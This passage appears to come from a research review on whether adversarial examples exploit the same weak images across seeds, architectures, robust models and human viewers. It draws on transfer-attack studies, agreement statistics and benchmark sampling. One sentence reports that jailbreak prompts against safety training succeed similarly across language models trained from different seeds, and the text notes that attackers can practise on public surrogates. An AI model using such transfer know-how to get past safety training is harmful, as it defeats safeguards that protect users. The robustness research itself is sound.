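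Chance differences on individual images can't produce a spread that large. If each of the 100 results were an independent coin flip for each network, the standard deviation would be 5 points. Some networks must have been stronger overall than others. Le and Cao split the images into two halves of 50 and found that the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the budget.

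On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the spread between seeds was mostly 5 to 6 points, and the correlation between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The differences between seeds depended more on which images the researchers looked at. But with such a small spread and only 50 images in each half, one would also expect a low correlation by chance.

The MNIST result matters for any count of images that can be attacked on every network. Suppose one copy resists attack on 90% of the images at some budget and another resists on only 10% at the same budget. The two sets of weak images will differ greatly, even if the order of the images from weakest to strongest is the same for both copies. Anyone comparing copies at a fixed budget can therefore mistake a difference in overall strength for a difference in which images are weakest. Le and Cao don't report whether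 the same images failed first on every network.

*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) compared the classification margins of two networks trained on a two-class version of CIFAR. An image's margin is the gap between the network's score for the right class and its score for the alternative. A small margin often goes with a short distance to the decision boundary, although the distance also depends on how fast the scores change as the image changes. By the end of training, the two networks shared 63% of their 200 smallest-margin images, so more than a third of the weakest images on one network were not among the weakest on the other. If the training set contained all 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of two classes, unrelated rankings would give an overlap of about 2%.

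*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* comes closest to measuring minimal perturbations for the same images across random seeds, and in its MNIST comparison, the image mattered more than the seed. The experiment used five seeds each for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The attack first looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, so the comparison between seeds covers a series of distances for each image, not just the smallest.

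Networks trained from different seeds may agree more closely on MNIST than on other datasets. Most MNIST pixels are close to fully black or fully white, so an attack has little room to move them in one direction. The same paper found that many of the altered digits lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the limit on pixel values. That limit is the same for every seed, so it could make the distances more alike than they would be for photographs. The MNIST results varied so little that the researchers trained only one seed of each CIFAR-10 network. The comparison is therefore untested on CIFAR-10, where most of the other evidence lies.

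*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the success rates of individual prompts designed to get past safety training. These rates correlated at 0.81 between models pretrained on the same data from different seeds, and at 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their later training.

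## Whether different architectures are weak on the same inputs

Retraining a network doesn't change its architecture, so the next step is to compare different architectures on the same images. Their agreement is easy to overstate, because two networks that each fail often will fail on many of the same images by chance.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that, at some budget, 60% of a set of images are weak for one network and 60% are weak for another. Even if the two groups of weak images are unrelated, 36% of the images will be weak for both networks, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Another 16% will be weak for neither, so the networks will agree on 52% of the images by chance.

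Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed share of images on which the networks agree and $p_e$ for the share expected by luck,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If 45% of the images in the example were weak for both networks, 25% would be weak for neither. The networks would agree on 70% of the images, so kappa would be (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.38.

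Kappa has the same problem as other fixed-budget comparisons when one network is much stronger than the other. If one network is weak on 10% of the images and the other on 90%, kappa can't exceed about 0.02, even if both rank the images identically.

Rank correlation avoids this problem because it needs no budget. We order the images by minimal perturbation for each network and compare the two orders. With $d_i$ for the difference between image $i$'s two ranks and $n$ for the number of images, Spearman's version is

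$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With 1,000 images, the correlation between two unrelated orders is rarely outside ±0.06.

In the first section's linear example, one model ranks the four inputs d, b, c, a and the other ranks them d, c, b, a, so the rank correlation is 0.8. At a budget of 0.5, kappa is 0, because each model is weak on two inputs and they share only one. At a budget of 0.35 or 1.1, kappa is 1. The same eight distances can therefore give perfect agreement or no agreement beyond chance, depending on the budget.

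### Seven networks on ImageNet

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) compared seven networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Five were convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), which scan an image with small filters. The other two were vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L), which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They used only the 19,025 validation images that all seven networks classify correctly, about 38% of the validation set.

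Each network served in turn as the surrogate for the other six, giving 42 surrogate-target pairs. The researchers picked a wrong class at random and attacked the surrogate for up to 50 steps, trying up to five classes if the attack failed. After every step they checked whether the altered image also fooled any of the other six networks, and they saved the smallest perturbation that fooled each one. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

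The preprint used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which looks for a small $\ell_2$ perturbation that puts the wrong class ahead by a set margin. The published version added MI-FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps with momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

In the preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues found that 3,445 images transferred in none of the 42 pairs, while about 1,213 transferred in more than 25. At the PGD transfer rates in the published version, an average image transfers in about nine pairs. If the successes in each pair fell on images at random, we would expect fewer than one image never to transfer. At most a handful would transfer in more than 25 pairs, even if a success with either attack counted.

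The pairs are not really independent, because one attack on a surrogate supplies the examples for all six targets. A lucky choice of wrong class could therefore produce six successes at once. But an image can transfer in more than 25 pairs only if it transfers from at least five surrogates, and the researchers attacked each surrogate separately. Only 20 of the pairs are between two convolutional networks, so each of these images must also have transferred in at least six pairs that involve a transformer. It may still never have fooled a transformer, since 30 of the pairs have a convolutional target.

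Which images never transferred depends heavily on the attack. According to Ozbulak and colleagues' supplement, MI-FGSM examples made on VGG-16 fooled SqueezeNet for 18,301 of the images, so at most 724 can have resisted transfer under all three attacks. Most of the 3,445 resisted transfer only under the first two.

### Images that random noise can flip

Ozbulak and colleagues also altered the images without attacking any network, using uniform noise, Gaussian noise and changes in contrast, all within the same $\ell_\infty$ budget. In the preprint, these alterations changed at least one network's prediction for 9,392 images, about half of the set. The percentages in the published version imply about 9,600.

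AlexNet and SqueezeNet account for most of these changes. Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's prediction on 35.9% of the images and AlexNet's on 19.4%, compared with about 6% for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and about 3% for the transformers. An image whose prediction changes under noise is therefore usually weak for an older or smaller convolutional network. We can test whether the same images are also easier to attack on other networks.

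With MI-FGSM, the transfer rates were:

| Surrogate and target | Images that noise flipped | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 81.9% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B | 36.6% | 13.7% |
| ViT-B to ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 46.2% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 74.7% | 52.6% |

The images that noise flipped were easier to attack in every pair, including the pair of transformers. The gap was wider with weaker attacks. With CW, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B for 3.8% of the images that noise flipped and 0.2% of the others.

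Noise had already flipped some of these images on ViT-B itself, which would make them easy targets for any attack on that model. But the three kinds of alteration together flipped at most 1,090 images on ViT-B. If we remove all of those and assume that every one was a successful transfer, the rate in the second row would still be at least 28%, twice the rate for the other images.

This is fairly good evidence that something about an image's vulnerability carries over from convolutional networks to transformers, but the agreement is far from complete. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B, kappa between "noise flipped the image for some network" and "the attack transferred" is about 0.23, where the largest value possible with these totals is about 0.50.

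### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Attacks made on convolutional networks rarely fooled the transformers. With PGD, the success rate in these ten pairs ranged from 2.4% to 5.9%. The published version's stronger attack, MI-FGSM, raised it to between 13.7% and 46.3%. Averaging over the pairs gives:

| Surrogate and target | Pairs | PGD | CW | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
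| Convolutional to convolutional | 20 | 26.1% | 22.0% | 80.4% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 10 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 24.8% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 10 | 24.3% | 8.1% | 81.2% |
| Transformer to transformer | 2 | 55.9% | 20.5% | 74.2% |

With PGD and MI-FGSM, attacks made on transformers fooled convolutional networks about as often as attacks made on other convolutional networks did, but attacks made on convolutional networks failed more often on transformers. We might not expect this difference if the attacks failed only because the two kinds of network rely on different patterns.

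Part of the explanation is that AlexNet and SqueezeNet are easy to fool wherever the attack comes from. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the two stronger convolutional networks, give a fairer comparison. PGD examples made on one of them fooled the other on 28% to 29% of the images. Examples made on the transformers fooled these two networks on 11% to 16%, while examples made on the two networks fooled the transformers on only 3% to 4%. Attacks do seem to transfer better between similar architectures, but the transformers were also harder to fool in general. This greater resistance is a model effect, and it leaves open whether the order of the images from easiest to hardest to attack is different for transformers.

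How well an attack transfers also depends on the surrogate model used to create it. Attacks created on convolutional networks with a little adversarial training transfer to transformers much better than those from networks without it, even when the attacker wants one particular wrong class.

In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment, adversarial examples almost never made the target model predict the wrong class chosen for the attack. With PGD, they did so on at most 1.2% of the images for any pair of convolutional networks, and on almost none when the surrogate was convolutional and the target was a transformer. The researchers saved the examples with the smallest perturbations that changed the target's prediction at all, which probably lowers these figures.

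*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, reports that 71% of the transferred examples ended up in one of the five classes that the model had ranked highest for the unaltered image. Many of the errors were between classes with similar meanings. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky". A photograph of a husky is probably close to some boundary in any network that learned those labels. If perturbations from another architecture mostly push images into classes that were already nearby, transfer depends a good deal on how close the unaltered image was to another class. For classes as similar as these, that closeness comes from the choice of classes as well as from the photograph.

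### What this means for benchmarks

Attacking all of ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so many studies use a sample. To see how much the choice of images matters, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images and computed the PGD transfer rate from ViT-B to ViT-L for each. The rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, although the networks and the attack were the same every time.

That range is about what sampling error alone produces. The rate over all 19,025 images is 44.7%, so a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The extremes of 10,000 such samples should lie almost four standard errors from the average, at roughly 39% and 51%. The range would be the same whether or not the images that failed on this pair also failed on others, so it is not evidence that different architectures are weak on the same images.

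The choice of test images can affect benchmark comparisons. If two research groups test their attacks on separate random samples of 1,000 images, the attacks' success rates could differ by up to about four percentage points because of the samples alone. With 100 images each, the difference could be about 14 points. Testing both attacks on the same images removes most of this problem.

A non-random sample can distort the transfer rate more than a random one. For the same pair of transformers and the same attack, the transfer rate was 59.1% on images whose classification had changed under noise and 29.9% on the rest. A benchmark that happened to favour either group would differ from the true average by about 15 points, more than any of the 10,000 random samples did. Ozbulak and colleagues published a list of the fragile images so that others can leave them out. Leaving them out makes a test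 harder and perhaps more informative, but the resulting rate describes only the less fragile half of the images.

### Forty attacks on three small networks

Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, tested many more attacks than networks. They used 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 50 from each class, and three convolutional networks (LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11). Their 17 attacks included gradient methods as well as blurring, noise, rotation and inverted colours. They counted each attack separately for each norm, which gave 40 versions.

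Idika and Akturk found that most images were sensitive to about 10 of the 40 attacks, and that some were sensitive only when one particular network was the target. For 23 images, every attack produced an altered image that all three networks got wrong, whichever network served as the surrogate. They take this as a sign that some inputs are inherently sensitive.

All three networks may have misclassified the 23 images even without an attack. Idika and Akturk do not say that they removed such images, and LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11 had test accuracies of 66.6%, 76.0% and 85.9%. Without an attack, all three networks would misclassify about 6 of the 500 images if their errors were independent, and about 71 if LeNet and AlexNet also misclassified every image that VGG-11 did. The observed 23 is well within this range.

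The budgets make this explanation more likely. Idika and Akturk used a budget of 1.0 in every norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.0 allows any image to become any other. In the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums the changes to all 3,072 values, it allows an average change of only 0.0003 per value. Three networks would hardly ever all misclassify an image with such faint random noise unless they already misclassified the original. The experiment needs to be repeated using only images that all three networks classify correctly, the condition Ozbulak and colleagues set.

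### Ranking images by distance

Transfer experiments measure how an image responds to a perturbation made for another network. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) instead ranks images by the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack can find. This is one of the paper's five measures for distinguishing typical images in a dataset from outliers, since typical images should be farther from the decision boundary.

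They applied the measures to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report that the results stay much the same after large changes to the training settings or even to the architecture. If that is right for the distance ranking, it is fairly direct evidence that different architectures are weak on much the same inputs.

The published correlations do not test this claim, because they compare the five measures with one another, not one architecture with another. The researchers do seem to have checked, since they rejected two other candidate measures for being inconsistent. The size of the loss gradient varied too much between trained networks, and the point in training at which a network learns each image ranked the images differently for different architectures. The distance ranking presumably passed the same checks, but without a number we can't tell whether its correlation between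 architectures was 0.5 or 0.95.

Carlini and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing two rankings of ImageNet images, one by distance from the decision boundary and one by how closely the predictions of different models agree. They used 11 pretrained networks, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception models, and found that the distance ranking correlated most strongly with this agreement and with the models' confidence. So images far from the boundary tend to be ones on which architectures give similar answers. All 11 networks were convolutional, so the result does not extend to transformers.

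On the three smaller datasets, distance to the decision boundary correlated most strongly with a measure of stability under further training. To measure stability, the researchers trained a network, continued its training on held-out images, and recorded how much its output changed for each original image. The output changed most for images close to the boundary, where a small change to the image or a small shift in the boundary can easily affect the result.

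People's judgements also followed the ranking to some degree. Carlini and colleagues showed 400 online participants grids of nine images from one class and asked them to pick the best or worst example. For MNIST, about 25% of the choices for the worst digit came from the 10% of images with the shortest adversarial distances, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The weakest digits were therefore more likely than others to be badly written, but most of the digits that people picked as worst were not among them.

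Networks classify images of the digit 1 with very high confidence, yet these images lie close to the decision boundary. A 1 has few bright pixels, so a little extra ink may be enough to change the classification. If 1s are close to the boundary in every architecture, the distances for two networks could have a high rank correlation simply because the 1s rank near the bottom in both, even if the order among the 1s differed. Researchers comparing architectures should therefore also compute the correlation within each class.

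### Similar models and weak images

A high transfer count can mean that an image is easy to attack on many networks, or that the networks are alike. Hwang, Han and colleagues use transfer to measure how similar two architectures are, reasoning that it carries information about the networks' gradients and decision boundaries.

An image can be weak under one meaning and not the other. If an image is weak for all seven of Ozbulak and colleagues' networks but each network needs a different perturbation, its transfer count is 0. Another image could be strong for both transformers and still have a count of at least 20, if one perturbation fools all five convolutional networks. The transfer count would then rank the second image as weaker, although the first is weak for more networks. Adding more convolutional networks to the set would make this error worse.

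The choice of surrogate also affects the count. *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (Maho, 2023) found that an attacker who picks the surrogate at random may do far worse than one who queries the target directly. Maho's proposed evaluation focuses on how large the perturbation has to be, which is also a better basis for comparing images than whether an attack succeeds within one fixed limit on perturbation size.

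For each image, Ozbulak and colleagues compared the size of the smallest perturbation that transferred between any pair of models with the image's transfer count. The correlation was −0.67 in the $\ell_2$ norm and −0.61 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so images that transferred often tended to need smaller changes. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an image with more successful transfers has more chances to produce a small perturbation.

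The same records could be used to measure how far a convolutional network and a transformer agree on which images are easy to attack. For each image and target network, the researchers had the smallest perturbation from any of the other six networks that fooled the target. Its size is only a loose upper bound on the image's minimal perturbation for the target, because nobody attacked the target directly. The images could be ranked by this size for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B, and the two rankings correlated. Attacking each network directly would be better, because the result would not depend on which surrogates happened to resemble the target.

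Two opposing biases would probably affect such a correlation. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images that all seven networks classify correctly, which removed most of the images that are difficult for every network. Leaving out one end of the range usually lowers a correlation. But if the attack works poorly on the same images for every network, for example because of the limit on pixel values, this shared error makes the networks look more alike than they are.

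### The shared training data

Even a high rank correlation would not show that the weakness lies in the images themselves. All seven networks learned the ImageNet classes from the same labelled photographs, so the agreement could come from that shared training data. Detectors that predict an unseen network's weak inputs, such as Raina and Gales's, can work equally well whether the weakness comes from the images or the training data.

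One could separate the two explanations by training two architectures on each of two separate collections of photographs with the same classes, then attacking all four networks on the same test images and ranking the images by how easy they are to attack. If the order is nearly the same for networks that share neither architecture nor training data, the weakness probably belongs to the images or to the task. If the order changes much more with the training data than with the architecture, the shared-data explanation is better. One would also need to retrain each network on the same data to measure how much the order changes by chance alone.

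Carlini and colleagues trained networks on different sets of 5,000 images, some sets containing typical images and others outliers, and measured each network's average adversarial distance. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on typical images were about twice as robust as those trained on outliers, while on MNIST there was no significant difference. So the choice of training images can move the boundary a long way even when the architecture stays the same. They reported only average distances, so it is unclear whether the weakest images also differed between networks.

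## Whether weak inputs stay weak for robust models and for people

The same images may be weak for networks with different architectures only because those networks learned the same fragile patterns from the same photographs. Adversarial training uses the same photographs and labels but discourages reliance on those patterns, and people learn to recognise animals and vehicles without any such dataset. If weakness is a property of the image, the images weakest for ordinary networks should also be the weakest for adversarially trained ones, and people should find them harder to recognise than other images.

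A fixed attack budget is a poor way to compare an ordinary network with a robust one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked 500 photographs at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on all of them and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32.2%. Because the ordinary network failed on every image, this result can't show whether the images that fooled the robust network were also weaker than the rest for the ordinary one. Robust networks still resist attack on many images at the usual budgets, so comparing them with one another is more informative.

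### How many images robust models still get wrong

*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard of robust models, most of which anyone can download. It scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard in July 2026 at a budget of 8/255. The newest was from 2024. Their average accuracy under attack was 53.4%. The best model correctly classified 75.28% of the test images under attack and 93.6% without an attack. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 46.7% under attack at a budget of 4/255.

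Ordinary networks fail on nearly every CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, but the best robust model withstood AutoAttack on three-quarters of them. So at most about 25% of the test images are universally attackable over any set of models that includes this one, as far as AutoAttack can detect. For most images, weakness at this perturbation size comes from how networks are usually trained.

The same remaining quarter of images could be weak for every robust model, or each model could fail on largely different images. One cannot tell which is true from overall accuracy, but one could attack the downloadable models on the same images and count how many models fail on each image.

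### Hard images in adversarial training

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked images by how they behave during adversarial training. With $f_t$ for the network after epoch $t$ (one pass through the data) and $T$ for the number of epochs, they define the learning stability of an image $x$ with label $y$ as

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\Big|\{\,t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\,\}\Big|,$$

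where $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation. An image that the network classifies correctly under attack after 40 of 160 epochs scores 0.25.

They report that this score ranked CIFAR-10 training images consistently across random starts, training lengths, three adversarial training methods and three architectures. The lowest-ranked images looked ambiguous to them, and some seemed to fit their labels poorly. This is the best evidence that robust networks agree on which images are hard, and it favours the view that the weakness lies in the input.

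Learning stability does not measure distance to the boundary, but Dong and colleagues also estimated each image's minimal perturbation, averaged over ten training runs, and found that the unstable images tended to lie closer to the boundary. They report that learning stability was more consistent across training methods and architectures than resistance to perturbation was. Robust networks may therefore differ more in their minimal perturbations than in which images are hard for them to learn. The networks were also all trained on the same labels, and an image with a doubtful label would be hard for any of them to learn. Dong and colleagues inspected the hardest images by eye and concluded that wrong labels were not the whole explanation.

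Differences between classes could also produce some of the agreement, as they might for handwritten 1s. In other experiments, Dong and colleagues found some evidence that images also differ in hardness within a class. They split the training set into a stable half and an unstable half, with the same number of images from each class in both. Adversarial training on the stable half gave high robustness that lasted to the end of training. On the unstable half, robustness was much lower and fell as training went on, a problem known as robust overfitting.

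Even if an image's hardness is stable across robust networks, its effect on training depends on what the network is being trained to do. With ordinary training, the unstable half gave better accuracy on unaltered test images than the stable half. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar contrast between the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images. PGD training failed and overfitted severely on the hardest images but did not overfit on the easiest. Ordinary training did not overfit severely on either set.

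### Giving weak images more weight

Some training methods use differences in vulnerability directly. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) multiplies the loss on each attacked image by a weight $\omega$:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\omega(x,y)\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\,\big].$$

An image's weight depends on how many attack steps it takes to fool the current network. Images near the boundary need few steps and get larger weights. Dong and colleagues state the opposite in one place, but they also say the method emphasises hard images, which by their own measurements lie near the boundary. A related method, MART, gives more weight to images when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label.

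If vulnerability were a fixed trait of each image, GAIRAT's weights should settle during training. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking of the images is more stable than the values. Learning stability varied a lot with the length of training, because a network that trains for long enough eventually fits every training image, but the ranking stayed consistent.

That ranking can hide large changes during training, because each score is an average over the whole run. Suppose one image fails under attack for the first 50 of 100 epochs and resists for the rest, while another fails in every second epoch. Both have a learning stability of 0.5, but the first image's weight would settle after the halfway point, while the second's would keep changing. To find out which pattern is typical, one could record the weights at every epoch and correlate their order between late epochs and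 between training runs.

A weight can also change because the attack gets worse at finding the boundary. Dong and colleagues cite GAIRAT and MART as methods whose emphasis on hard images is associated with overestimated robustness, where a network looks stronger against PGD than it is against better attacks. They tested the effect of hard images by comparing networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 with networks trained without the least stable 20%. Training on the full set gave about 2 percentage points more accuracy under PGD, even when PGD took 1,000 steps. Against two attacks that use only the network's answers, the advantage was within the variation between runs. Against AutoAttack and transferred examples, the networks trained on the full set sometimes did worse.

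Dong and colleagues suspect that hard images from different classes, which lie close to the boundary, distort the loss surface there and make it difficult for gradient-based attacks to follow. If so, an image can take more PGD steps to fool even though its minimal perturbation is no larger. GAIRAT would then treat the image as less vulnerable, although only the measurement had changed.

### Which pixels robust models are sensitive to

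Wang and colleagues ask whether defences that aim at the same kind of robustness end up with the same weaknesses. If they do, an attacker could practise on a public model and use the results against a private one. To compare models, they draw what they call adversarial sensitivity maps:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss for every colour value in an image.
2. Replace each gradient value with 0 if its size is at most 0.00001, and otherwise with +1 or −1 according to its sign.
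3. Compare two models' maps of the same image by cosine similarity, and average the result over 100 images that all the models classify correctly.

Two four-value maps (+1, 0, −1, 0) and (+1, +1, −1, 0), for example, have a similarity of 2/√6, or about 0.82.

The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and robust ones. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even when their architectures differed, and their sensitive pixels were concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture. So robust classifiers are somewhat alike in where a small change affects them and in which direction.

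Wang and colleagues then attacked each of four robust classifiers with PGD at 4/255 and tested the resulting images on the others. Each cell gives the share of 500 images on which the target failed. Where the surrogate and target are the same model, the attack is direct.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
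| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

The transfer rate averages 5.8% over the 12 pairs. In every pair, at least two-thirds of the images that a direct attack broke survived the transferred attack. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images, although the two have the same architecture. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared 181 models and also found that attacks on defended models work better when the surrogate is also defended. The difference averaged 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, even for their least effective defended surrogate, and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

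Transfer was much higher between purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues tested eight, including blurring, JPEG compression and diffusion models, which add noise and then remove it. Some purifiers have no usable gradient, so the researchers added random noise to the image and recorded which pixels of the cleaned image still depended on that noise. All pairs of purifiers had positive similarity. Attacks made through one simplified diffusion purifier succeeded against the eight others on 58% to 96% of images.

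However, the same ordinary ResNet-50 always classified the cleaned images, so the shared weakness may come partly from that classifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee that attacks transfer, because attacks made through a simple blur fooled several of the diffusion purifiers on fewer than 10% of images.

The result closest to a comparison of inputs comes from systems that answer questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. Direct attacks on a system with the robust encoder SimCLIP succeeded on 12.8% of images. Attacks made on another robust encoder, FARE, and then used against SimCLIP succeeded on 11.6%. The two encoders probably share most of their weak images, but they also have the same architecture and were tested with the same language model.

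### Why the same pixels need not mean the same images

A sensitivity map does not show how far an image is from the decision boundary. In the first section's linear example, both models have only positive weights, so their maps are identical for every input and the similarity is 1. But input b is 0.4 from the first model's boundary and 1.0 from the second's.

Two models can also share a weak input even when their maps are completely different. For example, the two earlier models that each use only one coordinate have a map similarity of 0, but the same input lies close to both boundaries.

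Some evidence suggests that robust networks place their boundaries differently from one another. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested a claim that adversarially trained networks all converge on much the same solution. On unaltered images, pairs of networks gave the same answer less often as their robustness increased. Some of this decrease probably comes from lower accuracy, since stronger adversarial training usually causes more errors on unaltered images, and two networks can make errors on different ones.

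The networks' internal representations became more similar on ImageNet as robustness increased, though not clearly so on CIFAR-10. Klabunde and colleagues traced the networks' differing answers to the last layer, which turns the representation into a class, and found that retraining this layer made the answers more alike. Robust networks could therefore represent a picture in similar ways and still have their decision boundaries at different distances from it. They did not attack the images, so they could not measure how often this happens.

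### Which unaltered images people find hard

Researchers can count how often people misidentify an image, though they have no measured decision boundary for people. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) showed people photographs for 17 milliseconds each and asked which of 16 kinds of animal they had seen. An adversarially trained ResNet-50's raw score for the correct class predicted people's errors fairly well. When one correct and one incorrect human response are picked at random, the image behind the correct response has the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship also held for unmodified photographs alone.

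They compared this score with other measures of difficulty, including the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Perturbation size predicted human errors less well than the score did, and adding it and the other measures to the score did not improve the prediction. Measuring perturbation size on a robust network instead of an ordinary one helped only slightly. This counts against a simple version of the input view, in which an image is close to the boundary because it is hard to recognise.

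The comparison is slightly biased against the minimal perturbation, though. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, so a husky may lie very close to the boundary with another breed and still be unmistakably a dog to someone choosing between 16 kinds of animal. A fairer test would count only perturbations that change the kind of animal.

Talbot and colleagues also altered photographs to raise the robust network's score for the correct class. People then recognised the animals more often, especially when the alterations were larger. Alterations based on an ordinary network had almost no effect. So people and robust networks respond to some of the same changes, even though the network's minimal perturbation poorly predicts which pictures people get wrong.

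### Images that stop showing their original class

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to classify attacked images that a robust model got wrong. The CIFAR-10 network they trained correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

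Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

| Attacked images that fooled the network | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: still recognisable as the original class | 1,902 | 72% |
| Invalid: no longer recognisable as the original class | 727 | 28% |

About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Others no longer clearly showed any class.

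A score based on the original labels counts all 727 invalid images as the network's errors. If a picture of a horse now looks like a deer to people, the answer "deer" still counts as wrong and "horse" as right. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Most of its errors remain, on images that people can still recognise.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set. This assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, which they were not shown. The estimate implies that they were about 64% accurate on the 2,629 images they did see.

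People would have made some of these errors without the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. That puts their accuracy on the unaltered versions at 85% if the 25% is a proportion, or 89% if it is a difference in percentage points. An average person therefore got 300 to 400 of these images wrong before the attack and about 950 after it. The increase of roughly 600 is about 6% of the whole test set.

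The deceptive images are the best evidence for weakness in the input. If people see a horse in the original and a deer in the attacked version, any classifier that agrees with them on both must have a boundary within 8/255, or about 0.031, of the original. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes that Yang and colleagues found were 0.212 apart. Searching the dataset for close pairs misses cases like the horse and deer because the attacked image isn't in the dataset. About 280 attacked images, under 3% of the test set, were deceptive, and people may have misread some of those before the attack.

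The human study could undercount images that are weak for people, because the attack targeted a network and a perturbation designed to confuse people might make more images unrecognisable. It could also overcount them, since each image's status depends on the answers of three researchers and GPT-4, and a larger group might recognise some of the invalid images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the performance of many adversarially trained networks and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect training data. They note that this is close to their estimate for humans. The match could be a coincidence, because the human estimate depends on one network's failures and on the assumption about the images that people did not see.

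One proposal is to remove from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid, meaning that people can no longer recognise their class. But whether people can recognise a perturbed image depends on the perturbation, which in turn depends on the network under attack. A perturbation of the same photograph that fools another robust network might leave the class obvious to people. One could attack several robust networks on the same photographs and show people every perturbed version. If people could not recognise the class of certain photographs whichever network was attacked, it would be reasonable to call those photographs weak in themselves.

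## Predicting which inputs an unseen model will get wrong under attack

A company may want to know which inputs its classifier will get wrong under attack without attacking every one, and an attacker may want to know the same about a network they can't inspect. Both can take measurements on another network they have access to. Those measurements help only if the two networks are weak on similar inputs, so the accuracy of the predictions is evidence of how much networks share weaknesses.

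### Attacking a stand-in network

The most direct method is to attack a stand-in network, record the smallest successful perturbation for each input, and assume that the order of the inputs by perturbation size is the same for the target. This is slow, and the order could depend on the attack.

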